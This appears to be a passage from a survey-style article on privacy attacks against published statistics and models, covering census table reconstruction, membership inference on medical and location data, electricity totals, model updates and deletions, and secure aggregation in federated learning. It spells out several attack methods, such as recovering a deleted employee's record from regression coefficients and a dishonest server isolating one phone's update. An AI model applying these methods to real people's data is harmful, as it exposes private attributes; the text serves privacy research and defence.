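The experiments give the attacker a generous supply of neighbours' records, but the attack hardly depends on them. When Mao and colleagues replaced those records with artificial ones generated from the published counts alone, DeSIA still identified 10% of people at the same false positive rate. The assumption that the target's combination of age, sex and race is unique affects the results more. When they relaxed it to include people who share that combination with others, provided that everyone in the group has the same Hispanic status, the true positive rate rose to 29%.

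The coin tosses make it harder to tell what the tables would add in practice. If a stranger can already guess someone's ethnicity from their age, race and neighbourhood, an accurate table reveals little that is new about them. People who don't fit the local pattern have the most to lose, because a stranger could use the table to correct a wrong guess about them. The coin tosses are closer to reality for attributes that strangers can't easily guess, such as a diagnosis.

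### Adding noise or publishing fewer tables

As a defense, Mao and colleagues also added Laplace noise to every count, with a separate privacy budget for each, and rounded the results. More noise steadily lowered the share of people DeSIA could identify with few false positives, but DeSIA still identified some people at every noise level tested. An attack that searches for a table matching all the counts exactly fared worse, because noisy counts may contradict one another, in which case no such table exists. DeSIA avoids this problem by using the counts as evidence rather than as exact constraints. Privacy budgets also add up across counts, so the overall guarantee is weaker than the budget for each count suggests.

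Publishing less helped too, and here it matters which tables go out.

| Tables published | AUC |
|---|---|
| Sex by age | 0.52 |
| The same, plus sex by age for Hispanic people | 0.64 |
| The same two, plus sex by age for white non-Hispanic people | 0.69 |
| All the tables | 0.75 |

The first table cannot reveal anybody's Hispanic status, because it doesn't include that attribute and the coin tosses removed any link between it and age or sex. The attack's score of 0.52 on this table is indistinguishable from guessing. But the attacker can use the table to learn how many people are in each group, which makes the second table more revealing. An organisation that reviews each table separately would miss this.

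The result also depends on the data. For another census survey, Mao and colleagues used simpler tables, with at most two attributes each, to try to infer whether people earned more than $50,000. All the attacks did worse there, although DeSIA still did best.

### When the attacker's copy is out of date

DeSIA uses facts that are mostly stable, like sex and race, or predictable, like age. Homer and colleagues' attack has the same advantage, since a person's genome is the same ten years later. Much of what companies collect about their users is less stable.

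Berrang, Ryan and Wooldridge (2026), in *Revisiting Assumptions for Membership Inference on Summary Statistics*, tested how well attacks work when the attacker's information has aged. They used blood levels of microRNAs, small molecules that regulate genes and that medical studies often measure. The published statistics are the average and standard deviation of each microRNA among a study's participants. The attacker has the same figures for a wider population, plus a blood profile of the target, and wants to know whether the target took part. The two attacks are Homer's distance test and a likelihood ratio test, which measures how much more probable the target's profile would be among the participants than in the population.

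With an exact copy of the data, the likelihood ratio test worked well. In a group of 65 prostate cancer patients with 466 microRNAs each, it had an AUC of 0.92 and identified 35% of participants at a false positive rate of 1%. With only 100 of the microRNAs, it still identified 26%.

Berrang and colleagues studied ageing data using repeated blood samples from 26 lung cancer patients, taken first after two weeks and then every three months. They published statistics on the first samples of eight patients at a time and gave the attacker a later sample from the target. For comparison, they also gave the attacker artificially altered versions of the original sample. The likelihood ratio test gave these results.

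| What the attacker has | AUC | Participants identified at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| The target's real later sample | 0.557 | 7.9% |
| First sample plus random noise of matching size | 0.998 | 98.1% |
| First sample plus a change predicted from the other patients | 0.821 | 44.4% |
| First sample plus the most similar patient's change | 0.804 | 41.0% |

Homer's test also fell to 0.571 with the real later sample. Berrang and colleagues conclude that something specific to each person's change defeats the attacks, but they do not identify its cause. One simple explanation is that many of the readings reflect temporary conditions on the day they were taken. The published average contains the target's readings from that day. Every artificial change is added to those same readings, whereas a real later sample replaces them.

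The drop is large, but its exact size is uncertain. Berrang and colleagues call accuracy with the exact data "moderate" on this dataset, which is hard to reconcile with 0.998 after adding noise. The dataset is also small, and 7.9% is still well above the 1% that guessing would give. On their third dataset, daily activity records from 35 Fitbit users, the AUC started at 0.75 and declined much more gradually. Old information about someone's habits may therefore stay useful to an attacker for longer than an old blood test would. The decline doesn't protect people from an attacker who has the same records as the operator, such as an employer with its own copy of the data.

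### Recognising the disease instead of the person

A participant in a prostate cancer study differs from the general population in having prostate cancer, so an attack that compares the two may detect the disease rather than the participant. To separate these effects, Berrang and colleagues compared groups of patients who all had the same disease to random groups of the same size drawn from the whole dataset. The members of a random group have no disease in common, so anything the attack detects there must come from their individual contributions.

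For all 19 diseases, the disease groups were easier to attack than random groups. On average, the AUC was 0.096 higher, and the share of participants identified at a 1% false positive rate was 27.8 percentage points higher. The test identified 91% of participants in a group of 45 patients with sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, compared with 20% in random groups of the same size.

Berrang and colleagues then removed 16 of the 65 prostate cancer patients from the study and recomputed the statistics. When they ran the attacks on those 16, the scores looked like those of the participants. An attacker would have wrongly concluded that the 16 patients were in the study.

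That part of the attack's success is not a leak from the study under the leave-one-out comparison. Someone who has the target's blood profile may still be able to infer a diagnosis, but they might also do so from any published research on how the disease shows up in blood. The 20% in random groups is the better estimate of how much privacy people lost by contributing, and it is still twenty times the rate of guessing.

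A limit that Berrang and colleagues prove makes the same separation. If an attacker sees m averages of n participants' data, and the target is equally likely to be a participant or not, then

minimum error ≥ ½ · (1 − √((m/4) · ln(n/(n − 1)) + ¼ · Σ_j δ_j²/σ_j²))

Here δ_j is how far the disease shifts measurement j, and σ_j is how much that measurement normally varies between people. The first term under the root comes from individual contributions and shrinks as n grows, while the second comes from the disease and does not depend on n. The proof assumes that the measurements are independent, follow a bell curve, and vary equally in both groups.

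When 466 measurements are averaged over 10,000 people with no disease in common, no attack can be right more than 55.4% of the time. If all 10,000 have a disease that shifts five of the measurements by half a standard deviation, that limit rises to about 78%, although each person's contribution to the averages is as diluted as before. High accuracy against a large group with a shared trait may therefore be very weak evidence of individual leakage.

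This criticism doesn't apply to DeSIA's main result, because the coin tosses removed any group trait the attack could have used. It applies to claims about medical studies that compare patients with the general public. It would also apply to an attack on the usage statistics of a company's teenage users if the test only detected that somebody behaves like a teenager.

### Whether anyone would try

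In these experiments, researchers give the attacker a genome, a blood profile or a census record and test what the attacker can do with it. The experiments cannot measure how often someone in real life has that information and a reason to use it. In 2008, NIH knew of no case in which anyone had used Homer's method against its datasets. It noted that an attacker would need a profile of at least 10,000 variants, which few people outside research could then obtain. The Scientist's *NIH reins in genome access* quoted David Craig, who led the team behind the method, as saying that NIH had taken the matter very seriously "even though it really sounds kind of farfetched".

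An attacker needs little computing power, since DeSIA takes about three minutes per target on 20 processor cores. The lack of known real-world attacks is weak evidence of safety, because someone who downloads a public table and runs the attack on one acquaintance leaves no trace that the publisher could notice.

The publisher holds the true data, so before releasing anything it can at least run the same attack on its own contributors to find out who would be exposed. It would have to check the results person by person, because it could hardly tell from DeSIA's average score of 0.75 that the tables expose one person in seven almost completely.

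## Attack experiments on statistics and models that are updated

Researchers have tested what an attacker can learn from repeated releases of counts, of models that a company updates, and of the sums that a server collects in federated learning.

### Commuters in hourly counts

In *Knock Knock, Who's There?*, Pyrgelis, Troncoso and De Cristofaro (2017) ran the first membership inference attacks on series of location counts. They used four weeks of journeys by the 10,000 most frequent users of London's Oyster travel card. For each group of travellers, they counted how many touched in or out at each of 582 stations in each hour. One week of these counts contains almost 98,000 numbers.

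The attacker knows the journeys of 1,100 people, including the target, and uses them to build hundreds of simulated groups, half of which include the target. The attacker then adds up each group's journeys, trains a classifier to tell which totals include the target, and applies it to the published counts. For groups of 10 people, the average AUC was as high as 0.99. It fell to 0.83 for groups of 100, and for groups of 1,000 the attack did little better than guessing.

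The earlier attack did poorly on groups of 1,000 because its classifier used only summary figures for each station, such as its average and maximum. *Measuring Membership Privacy on Aggregate Location Time-Series* (2019), by the same researchers, used a compressed version of the whole series instead. This raised the average AUC for groups of 1,000 by 65%, to more than 0.8. People who went to rarely visited places at unusual times were especially easy to detect.

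Guan, Guépin and colleagues (2024), in *A Zero Auxiliary Knowledge Membership Inference Attack on Aggregate Location Data*, then removed the need to know other people's journeys. They used phone records from a Latin American city, with hourly counts for about 500 areas over a month. Their attacker estimates from the published counts how busy each place and hour is, simulates people who move according to those estimates, and trains the classifier on groups of them. For groups of 1,000, the AUC was 0.99. Part of this success is trivial, because a count of zero at a place and time where the target was present proves that the target isn't in the group. But the AUC stayed above 0.9 after Guan and colleagues added noise to every count, which makes a zero unreliable as proof.

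The noise failed because it was only large enough to hide a single visit. With Laplace noise at ε = 1, each count has a typical error of about 1.4. Suppose the attacker adds up the 200 counts for the places and hours where the target was. If the target contributed, the total is 200 higher, and its noise is typically only about 20, although other people's movements add some uncertainty. A longer series gives the attacker more visits to add up. An attacker who knew only a random tenth of the target's visits still had an AUC of 0.84, even after the publisher had also hidden all counts of 1.

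Two defences brought the AUC below 0.55. The first added noise scaled to everything a person does in a day, with ε at 1 or less. The second hid all counts of 5 or less, but this removed 99% of the non-zero counts and left little worth publishing.

A defence that stops one attack may not stop a better one. Guan and colleagues also tested location data from tweets in Milan, with noise covering a whole day at ε = 4. Their attack had an AUC of 0.54 when they assembled its training groups at random, and 0.83 when they arranged the groups in pairs that differed by one person. Liu, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *Sub-optimal Learning in Meta-Classifier Attacks*, likewise found that the neural networks in earlier attacks had learned too simple a rule, so those experiments had understated the risk in noisy location counts.

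Pyrgelis and colleagues tested how the length of the series affects a different attacker, who has seen earlier weeks of counts for 150 groups of 1,000 commuters, knows which groups include the target, and then receives later counts for the same groups. The average AUC was 0.99 with a full week of new counts, 0.97 with only a Monday, and 0.91 with eight hours of a Monday. It was 0.80 with only a Saturday, probably because people's weekends are less regular. San Francisco taxis, whose routes depend on their passengers, were much harder to detect, with an AUC of 0.62 for a full week of counts on groups of 100 taxis.

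The commuter figures probably overstate the leak. A group of commuters has much the same pattern every week, so the attacker could have achieved these figures by recognising the group and recalling whether the target was in it. By the leave-one-out comparison, that is not a leak of the target's data, because the attacker could recognise the group from the other 999 people alone. The attacker's classifiers did about as well as guessing on new groups of 1,000.

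### Half-hourly electricity totals

*Membership Inference Attacks on Aggregated Time Series with Linear Programming* (Voyez, Allard and colleagues, 2022) uses electricity data to show more clearly what a longer series adds. In its attack, an energy company publishes half-hourly totals of the electricity used by a group of households, along with a fact about the group, such as its income. The attacker has every household's meter readings, perhaps from a data breach, but not their incomes. An attacker who worked out which households are in the group would learn their income too.

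Suppose there are six households and the company publishes the total for three of them, in units of 100 watt-hours.

| Half-hour | A | B | C | D | E | F | Published total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 13 |
| 3 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 10 |

There are 20 ways to choose three households from six, but only ABC, AEF and BDF add up to 10 in the first half-hour. In the second half-hour, the total to match is 13 and AEF used 10, which rules it out. In the third, the total is 10 and BDF used 8, so the group must be ABC.

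This is a subset-sum problem. It is very hard in general, but each new total adds an equation that the right group must satisfy, while the number of possible groups stays the same. In Dinur and Nissim's attack, the attacker instead knows who is in each group and is looking for the secret values.

Voyez and colleagues ran the attack with a commercial solver on real readings from Irish and London homes. In a population of 4,500 households, the attack needed roughly twice as many totals as there were households in the group. For a group of 225, that is about 450 half-hourly totals, or a little over nine days of readings. Once the group reached a quarter of the population, the number needed levelled off at about 2,250 totals, or 47 days. The solver did not always find a single answer, but in the most ambiguous successful run, the three groups that fitted the totals had 224 members in common.

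With shorter series, the attack usually failed because the solver ran out of time, but the totals may still have been enough to identify the households. There are about 10^386 possible groups of 225 households among 4,500. If each total, recorded to the watt-hour, left only one in 10,000 of the remaining groups, about a hundred totals would narrow them to one. A publisher that stops just short of 450 totals is therefore relying on attackers not having a better solver.

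The attacker must have everybody's readings, and the totals must be free of rounding and noise. These are demanding requirements, and Voyez and colleagues leave missing and approximate readings for future work. Their result is still a problem for publishers who treat a minimum group size as enough protection, as is common for electricity data, because a minimum size does little against this attacker if there is no limit on the length of the series.

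### A model before and after an update

To test their attacks on updated models, Jagielski and colleagues trained a simple classifier on 1,000 pictures of clothes, then updated it with 10 more. The attacker had to guess whether a given picture was one of the 10. The attacker was right 52% of the time with access to only the updated model, and 79% of the time with access to both versions.

The old version helps because a model's error on a picture depends both on whether the model trained on it and on how hard the picture is. The error may be high on an odd-looking coat that the model trained on, and low on a typical T-shirt that it didn't. The old model's error indicates how hard the picture was before the update. The attacker subtracts the new error from the old one, or takes their ratio, and flags the picture as part of the update's training data if the error fell a lot. The attacker needs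 the size of the errors for this, since Jagielski and colleagues prove that, under realistic assumptions, an attacker who knows only whether each version classified the picture correctly gains no accuracy from the old version.

The gain varied between datasets. The following figures are for small updates of 10 to 250 items and use a simpler measure of error than the one that gave 79%.

| Data | Accuracy with the updated model only | Accuracy with both versions |
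|---|---|---|
| Pictures of clothes | 53% | 72% |
| Photos of animals and vehicles | 53% | 68% |
| Film reviews | 50% | 63% |
| Shopping records | 51% | 58% |

The film-review model was BERT, a 2018 language model that is very small by today's standards, so its 63% is a poor guide to current chatbots.

Larger updates were safer. The best attack on the clothing model was 79% accurate when the update had 10 pictures and 70% accurate when it had 320. The attack was stronger when the new data differed from the old. In one test, a model had learned to tell animals from vehicles using cats and aeroplanes, and its update contained birds and cars. The attack was 56% accurate after a slight shift towards the new kinds and 69% accurate after a drastic one. Companies often update a model because the world has changed, so their updates may come when the new data is most exposed.

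A series of updates can also reveal when a person's data arrived. With eight updates to the photo classifier, the attacker picked the right update 38% of the time, compared with about 6% for random guessing. In a medical dataset, that date could show when a patient became ill.

One test used clothing pictures, half of which were new. The attack flagged 24% of the new pictures, and 86% of all the pictures it flagged were new. If only one in ten of the test pictures had been new, about 41% of the flagged pictures would have been new.

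Jagielski and colleagues also describe two earlier lines of work. Salem and colleagues reconstructed the new items themselves, including their labels, from changes in a model's answers after small updates that used only the new data. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues compared successive versions of language models and found that updates made it easier to extract training text. Jagielski and colleagues point out that some of the change in a language model's output may reflect the subject matter of the new data, which would not be a leak about any one contributor.

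### Deleting one employee's record

Deleting a record gives an attacker the same pair of models as adding one, with one model trained on the record and the other trained without it. The effect is easiest to see in linear regression, where the attacker can sometimes recover the whole deleted record.

Suppose a firm publishes a formula that predicts salary from years of service. A former employee asks the firm to delete their record, and the firm recalculates the formula without it. Let x be the employee's attributes, with a 1 in front for the formula's constant term, and let y be their salary. X and Y hold the attributes and salaries of everybody, including this employee. If β is the list of coefficients before the deletion and β′ the list after it, the standard least-squares method gives

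XᵀXβ = XᵀY

(XᵀX − xxᵀ)β′ = XᵀY − xy

Subtracting the second line from the first and rearranging gives

XᵀX(β − β′) = x · (y − xᵀβ′)

The right-hand side is the employee's attributes, x, multiplied by one number, r = y − xᵀβ′, which is their salary minus the new formula's prediction. The first entry of x is 1, so the first entry of that product is r. Dividing the other entries by r gives the employee's attributes, and adding r to the new formula's prediction gives their salary.

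For example, five employees have worked for 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 years. Before the deletion, the formula is 26 + 3 × years, in thousands. Afterwards it is 30 + 2 × years. The constant has changed by −4 and the slope by 1, taking the old formula minus the new one. XᵀX contains the number of employees (5), the sum of their years (30) and the sum of the squares of their years (220). The attacker computes

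5 × (−4) + 30 × 1 = 10

30 × (−4) + 220 × 1 = 100

So r is 10, and the deleted employee had worked for 100 / 10 = 10 years. The new formula predicts 50 for them, and adding r gives 60, so they earned 60,000.

The attacker needs XᵀX, which contains no salaries. An attacker who doesn't know it could estimate it from data on similar people elsewhere, but would then recover the record only approximately. A larger workforce adds little protection. With 10,000 employees, deleting one person's record barely changes the coefficients, but the equation still holds, so the attacker can scale the tiny change back up if the firm publishes enough decimal places. Deleting several people's records at once gives more protection, because the attacker then gets only the sum of their contributions.

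A neural network has no such formula, and two training runs on the same data can give different models, which hides part of the change caused by a deletion. Attacks on deletion from more complicated models therefore look for statistical traces. Chen and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise deleted items from the model's answers before and after the deletion. Jagielski and colleagues used this work as a comparison.

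### How secure aggregation works

In federated learning, the server could attack the update from each phone separately. Secure aggregation prevents this by masking each update with random numbers that cancel out in the sum. Suppose Ana's phone has an update of 5, Ben's has 8 and Cal's has 2, and all arithmetic wraps around at 100, so 105 becomes 5.

1. Each pair of phones agrees on a random number that the server doesn't know. Ana and Ben get 61, Ana and Cal get 27, and Ben and Cal get 90.
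2. In each pair, one phone adds the number to its update and the other subtracts it. Ana's phone sends 5 + 61 + 27 = 93. Ben's sends 8 − 61 + 90 = 37. Cal's sends 2 − 27 − 90 = −115, which wraps round to 85.
3. The server adds the three messages and gets 215, which wraps round to 15. This is the sum of 5, 8 and 2.

Ana's message of 93 reveals nothing about her update, because her random numbers were equally likely to produce any other message. A real update has many thousands of entries, and the phones mask each one. If a phone loses its connection halfway through, its random numbers no longer cancel. The phones therefore give one another pieces of their secrets beforehand, so that the remaining phones can help the server remove the leftover masks.

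The masks work as intended against an attack on a single phone's message. *Communication-Computation Efficient Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2020) tested a membership inference attack on updates with and without masks. Without masks, the attack was correct for roughly 61% to 70% of the records it flagged as training data. With masks, it was correct for about half, the same as guessing. But the masks don't change the sum, so any protection of the sum has to come from the number of phones in it.

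### Recovering updates from many sums

If different combinations of phones take part, the server can solve for each phone's update. Suppose the phones of Ana, Ben and Cal take part two at a time, and each sends the same update every time. The sums are 13 for Ana and Ben, 10 for Ben and Cal, and 7 for Ana and Cal. Adding the two sums that include Ana and subtracting the third gives 10, which is twice her update, so her update is 5.

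The attack requires knowing who took part in which round. *Gradient Disaggregation* (Lam, Wei and colleagues, 2021) infers this from maintenance statistics, which record how often each device trains. Operators keep these records partly to avoid draining people's batteries. The records might show, for instance, that Ana's phone took part three times in rounds 1 to 10. For each phone, a solver looks for a pattern of participation that fits both these counts and the sums. Every entry in the update follows the same pattern, so the solver has a great deal of evidence. This step is unnecessary if the operator logs exactly when each phone trains.

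In simulations where each phone took part in about a tenth of the rounds, 2,048 rounds were enough to recover the participation records of 1,024 phones, and from those the phones' updates. The attack took minutes on a 64-core computer. It failed whenever there were fewer rounds than phones, because that left fewer equations than unknowns. Less detailed statistics also made the attack harder. When the server had participation counts only for every 20 rounds instead of every 10, it recovered 23% of the records from 2,048 rounds and 91% from 4,096.

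Separating the updates makes other attacks much stronger. In one test, each phone's update came from a single photo. An existing method reconstructed the photo well from that phone's own update, but failed on the sum of 32 updates. After Lam and colleagues separated the sum into individual updates, the method worked as well as it did on one phone's update.

The attack works best if the server is dishonest. A phone's update depends on the current model, so its updates change as the model learns. The server can prevent this by secretly sending out the same model every round. Lam and colleagues tested this approach with 100 phones, 200 rounds and a photo classifier, and recovered all the participation records in most settings.

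They also tried the attack with a server that trains the model properly and only keeps what it receives. The result depended on how much each phone trained before replying. With 64 photos per phone, in batches of 8, the server recovered all the records after one or two passes through the photos, 30% after four, and none after eight. When the model learned ten times as fast, the attack usually failed.

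An honest server with millions of users would rarely meet these conditions, because it would need millions of rounds and most phones take part only occasionally. A dishonest server could meet them by repeatedly inviting the same few hundred phones. *Lotto* (2024) therefore proposes a way to choose participants that is secure against such a server.

A dishonest server may not need many rounds. In *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency*, Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese (2021) describe attacks in which the server sends different models to different phones. If the server tampers with every model except Ana's so that the other phones return zeros, the sum is Ana's update. This works without breaking the cryptography, no matter how many phones take part. The phones could block the attack by checking with one another that they all received the same model.

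### What a single sum reveals

*Secure Aggregation Is Not Private Against Membership Inference Attacks* (Ngo, Östman and colleagues, 2024) considers a server that follows the protocol but has narrowed a phone's update down to two candidates, and tries to tell from the sum which one the phone sent. The paper finds that secure aggregation gives weak protection even in a single round, because other people's updates do little to hide the phone's update when each update has very many entries.

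A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose n phones each send an update with d entries, all independent and of similar size. The server compares the sum with both candidates, entry by entry. The other phones blur each entry, but the small differences add up over all d of them. The gap between the two candidates exceeds the blur by a factor of about

√(2d / n)

With 1,000 phones and a million entries, the factor is about 45, so the server is practically certain to choose correctly. With 1,000 phones and 1,000 entries, it is about 1.4, and the server chooses correctly 76% of the time. To keep the server at 76% with a million entries, the operator would need a million phones in the sum.

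As with Dwork and colleagues' test on noisy averages, strong relations between the entries weaken the attack, and the server has to know a lot beforehand. Ngo and colleagues tested whether secure aggregation could replace differential privacy, which has to hold even against attackers who know that much. Their result shows that it cannot, but does not mean that a server could read a stranger's messages from a sum.

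*How Much Privacy Does Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation Guarantee?* (2022) measures how much information the sum carries about one phone's data, and likewise warns that secure aggregation alone clearly fails to give differential privacy in some situations. For example, if only one phone in a group has used a rare word, the entries for that word in the sum may come from that phone alone, however many others take part. The server then learns that somebody typed the word, and anyone who knows that only Ana would use it learns that she typed it.

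Some recent studies that use secure aggregation separately test whether the combined result reveals whose data went into it. *Privacy-preserving federated tensor decomposition of single-cell immune data* (2026) combines data on blood cells from several institutions and uses secure aggregation to hide each institution's contribution. It then runs a membership inference attack on the combined result, checking whether the published patterns fit the donors better than they fit other people.

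### Keeping the same group or changing it

Larger groups and fewer releases weaken most of these attacks, but changing the participants can strengthen or weaken them, depending on what information the attacker lacks.

The attacker in the electricity example knows every household's readings but not which households are in the group. If the group stays the same, each half-hour adds an equation about the same unknown members. Replacing some households every day would disrupt the attack, because the attacker would have to work out a different group each day.

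The server in Lam and colleagues' attack knows roughly who took part but not their updates, so it needs participation to change to get new equations to solve for them. *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2023) extends this approach by separating only a few features of the updates, which is enough to infer something about one participant. This gave more accurate membership inference than separating the whole update.

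Using each person's data only once weakens both attacks. If a million phones take turns in separate groups of 1,000, the server gets 1,000 sums with no phone in common, so subtracting one sum from another doesn't isolate anyone's data. The server also can't collect a long series of sums that include the same phone. This doesn't stop attacks by a server that tampers with the models, and a single sum with very many entries may still reveal something.

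Lam and colleagues suggest collecting fewer device statistics, or adding noise to them or to the updates, but acknowledge that this makes a federated learning system harder to manage. Operators would also lose a lot if they used each person's data only once. A keyboard model could perhaps learn from a different set of phones each day, but a dashboard that tracks how the same customers' habits change has to count those customers every week. For such a dashboard, the remaining option is to add enough noise to cover everything a customer contributes over the whole period.

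## The Census Bureau's attack on its own 2010 tables

*A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (Abowd, Adams and colleagues, 2023) describes the US Census Bureau's reconstruction attack on its own 2010 tables for the whole country. Unlike outsiders, the Bureau could check the attack's guesses about real people, because it holds the answers they gave. The 2010 tables were a single release, but the attack used 5 billion independent counts about 309 million people, or roughly 16 per person.

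### Swapped records, exact tables

Before computing the tables, the Bureau protected the records by swapping the locations of some households with those of similar households elsewhere. It chose mainly households that stood out in their neighbourhood. It then published more than 150 billion statistics from the swapped file. Many of them cover a single census block, which has about 50 residents on average and sometimes only one.

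The Bureau did not think that swapping alone made individual records safe to publish. When it released a sample of records, it included only one person in ten and gave no location more precise than an area of at least 100,000 people. Its tables had neither restriction, because it assumed that combining people into totals protected them enough. The attack tested this assumption by trying to reconstruct the swapped records from the tables.

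### Solving for the records

Abowd and colleagues used 34 of the 180 sets of tables. These count people by sex, age, race and ethnicity (Hispanic or not) for each block and each tract, a larger area of a few thousand people. Two of the block tables together give the exact number of males and females in each of 38 age bands, which are single years up to 21 and then ranges such as 25 to 29. From these, an attacker can list everyone on a block with the correct sex and age band. The attacker then has to assign each person one of 126 combinations of race and ethnicity.

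A solver treats each published count as an equation, as in the example of seven people on one block. The tables for one Alabama block show 16 residents, 12 black and 4 white, none of them Hispanic. The table of sex by age shows one man aged 67 to 69, and the version for white residents also shows one, so he must be white. Similar steps determine the other 15 records.

Many blocks have more than one solution, so Abowd and colleagues calculated the most that any two solutions for a block could differ. For 70% of populated blocks the maximum difference was zero, which means the solver had recovered every record for those blocks in the swapped file, though it recovered ages only to within a band. These blocks are smaller than average and contain 97 million people, just under a third of the population. Nationally, at most 20.1% of the reconstructed records could differ from the swapped file. The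 calculation uses only public data, so an attacker can also work out which blocks have been reconstructed with certainty.

Each extra table reduces the uncertainty about the underlying records. When Abowd and colleagues left out two of the tables on race, the number of records they could recover with certainty fell by 14 million.

They then compared the reconstruction with the confidential file of people's answers before swapping. With age in bands, 91.9% of the reconstructed records matched a record in that file, but only 46.6% matched with the exact year of age. Swapping had changed fairly little overall, since 96.4% of the swapped records still matched an original one. It had changed more on blocks with fewer than ten people, where only 74% matched.

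### Matching the records to names

The reconstructed records have no names, so an attacker needs an outside list of names to identify people. Abowd and colleagues looked for people on such a list who had the same block, sex and age as a reconstructed record, and copied the record's race and ethnicity onto the list. They counted a match as correct if the person had given the same race and ethnicity in the census.

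The Bureau tried two lists. One combined names, addresses, sexes and birth dates that it had bought from four commercial providers around 2010. Only 37% of this list's 287 million usable records agreed with the census on where the person lived, their sex and their age band. The other list came from the census itself and represented an attacker with excellent information. It had the correct details of 276 million people, though not their race or ethnicity.

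With the commercial list, the attack made 166 million matches, of which 68 million (41%) were correct. With the census list, it made 268 million matches, of which 209 million (78%) were correct.

These totals alone are not evidence of a leak. Abowd and colleagues also tried guessing that each person had the most common race and ethnicity on their block. This guess was right 76.6% of the time with the census list, almost as often as the attack, and 45.9% of the time with the commercial list, more often than the attack.

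### People who differ from their neighbours

Suppose that nine of a block's ten residents are white and one is Asian. If the Bureau had left out one of the white residents, an attacker would still correctly guess that this person was white. If it had left out the Asian resident, the tables would show nine white people, and the attacker would guess wrong. So an attacker who correctly infers the Asian resident's race from the tables has learned it from that person's own answer.

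Abowd and colleagues used this leave-one-out reasoning to choose the group for judging the attack. The group consists of the 3.4 million people who do not share the most common race and ethnicity on their block, live on a block with only one solution, and are the only person there of their sex and age band. With the census list, the attack found a match for 2.4 million of them and was right about 2.3 million of those, or 95.2%. It found no match for the other million because swapping had moved or altered their records.

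| How the attacker infers race and ethnicity | Correct for everyone matched | Correct for these unusual residents |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructed records | 77.9% | 95.2% |
| Commonest answer on the block | 76.6% | 2.5% |
| Random guess in proportion to the block's population | 66.3% | 20.2% |

Guessing the most common answer always fails for this group, because the group consists of people for whom that answer is wrong. The proportional guess is a fairer comparison, though even its 20% is inflated because the proportions include the person's own answer. But none of the methods uses people's names. A surname can be a strong clue to ethnicity, so for some people the tables add less than the full gap between 20% and 95%.

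With the commercial list, the attack was right about 560,000 of the 587,000 unusual residents it matched, which is again 95%. But this counts only people whom the list placed on the right block, and an attacker wouldn't know which entries those were. When Abowd and colleagues matched the whole commercial list against the confidential census file, only 49% of the matches were correct. The 95% therefore applies to an attacker who already knows where the target lived and how old they were, such as a neighbour, a landlord or an agency with good records, rather than to someone working through a commercial list.

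The attack also worked, though less reliably, on a much larger group of about 24 million people. They lived on blocks with fewer than 100 residents, and their race and ethnicity was not the most common one on their block. The attack was right about more than half of the people it matched in this group, at least 33 percentage points better than the proportional guess.

Abowd and colleagues used race as an example, though many people would not mind a neighbour learning their race. They point out that people may care more about other facts in the census, such as whether they are in a same-sex marriage or whether their child is adopted. They did not try to reconstruct those facts.

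### Would guessing do as well?

Most of the criticism of the attack came before the Bureau published separate results for unusual residents. In court papers from 2021, John Abowd, then the Bureau's chief scientist, said that the old methods exposed at least 52 million people and possibly 179 million. The blog post *shots taken shots returned regarding the census motivation for using differential privacy* (2021) quotes him as calling the results "conclusive, indisputable, and alarming".

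Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper, who study population data, objected that the Bureau had not calculated how many matches to expect by chance. *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identificationAttack* (Francis, 2022) describes their simulation. Ruggles and Van Riper created 10,000 imaginary blocks and filled them at random with people, using the national distribution of age and sex. They then filled the blocks at random again to make a mock reconstruction. They assumed that it would get race and ethnicity right 78% of the time, because on average 78% of a block's residents share its most common combination of the two. On average, 41% of the mock records matched on every attribute, compared with about 46% in the Bureau's own reconstruction.

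The comparison depends heavily on the size of the block. A random age and sex will match somebody on a block of 500 people more than 90% of the time, but will match the only resident of a block less than 1% of the time. Abowd and colleagues also object that the simulation allowed several random records to match the same resident, which inflates the match rate. The 46% came from requiring the exact year of age, which the block tables don't give for most adults. With age bands, the reconstruction is guaranteed to get everyone's sex and age right.

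Ruggles replied to a critic that an attacker would give up after discovering that most of the reconstructed data was wrong. This is a reasonable point about exact ages, but it doesn't apply to age bands, for which an attacker can prove that 97 million records match the swapped file.

Francis made a similar objection using real data. The Bureau had applied its 2020 protection, which adds noise to the counts, to the 2010 census so that people could judge the new method. Francis took those protected tables and guessed that everyone had the most common race and ethnicity on their block. This was right 75% of the time, as was the Bureau's attack, but it covered 98% of people rather than 85%. Francis needed only a person's address, not their age or sex. For 11% of people the guess was practically certain, because everyone on their block had the same race and ethnicity. Francis concluded that the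 Bureau's attack had not demonstrated a meaningful threat, since the Bureau publishes its tables so that people can learn such things about neighbourhoods.

The leave-one-out comparison settles both objections. The critics are right about the totals, and Abowd and colleagues now accept that guessing does about as well as the attack on average. Most of the 209 million correct matches are therefore weak evidence of a leak. But always guessing the most common answer fails for everyone who differs from it, and the attack does best on those people.

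Francis also suspected that the Bureau's attack would do about as well on the protected tables as on the swapped ones. When Abowd and colleagues later tested this, correct inferences among the 3.4 million unusual residents fell from 2.3 million to 147,000, and only 22% of the matches were correct, about the same as proportional guessing. If the attack had measured only neighbourhood patterns, which the protected tables preserve well enough for Francis's method to work, its performance should not have fallen so far.

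### 308,880 ways to assign thirteen ages

*A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack* (Muralidhar, 2022) argues that the reconstruction is one of a practically infinite number that fit the tables. In one Wyoming tract, the 13 black, non-Hispanic men aged 25 to 29 live on nine different blocks. The tract tables show that one is 25, seven are 26, two are 27, two are 28 and one is 29, but the block tables give only the age band. Muralidhar counts 308,880 ways to assign the ages.

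Muralidhar made ten reconstructions for all 338 men in that age band and matched each to a simulated list of names. About 80% of the records in each reconstruction matched a name, much as in the Bureau's. But on average, a record got the same name in any two reconstructions only 16% of the time, and no record got the same name in all ten. A match from one reconstruction could therefore be refuted with another.

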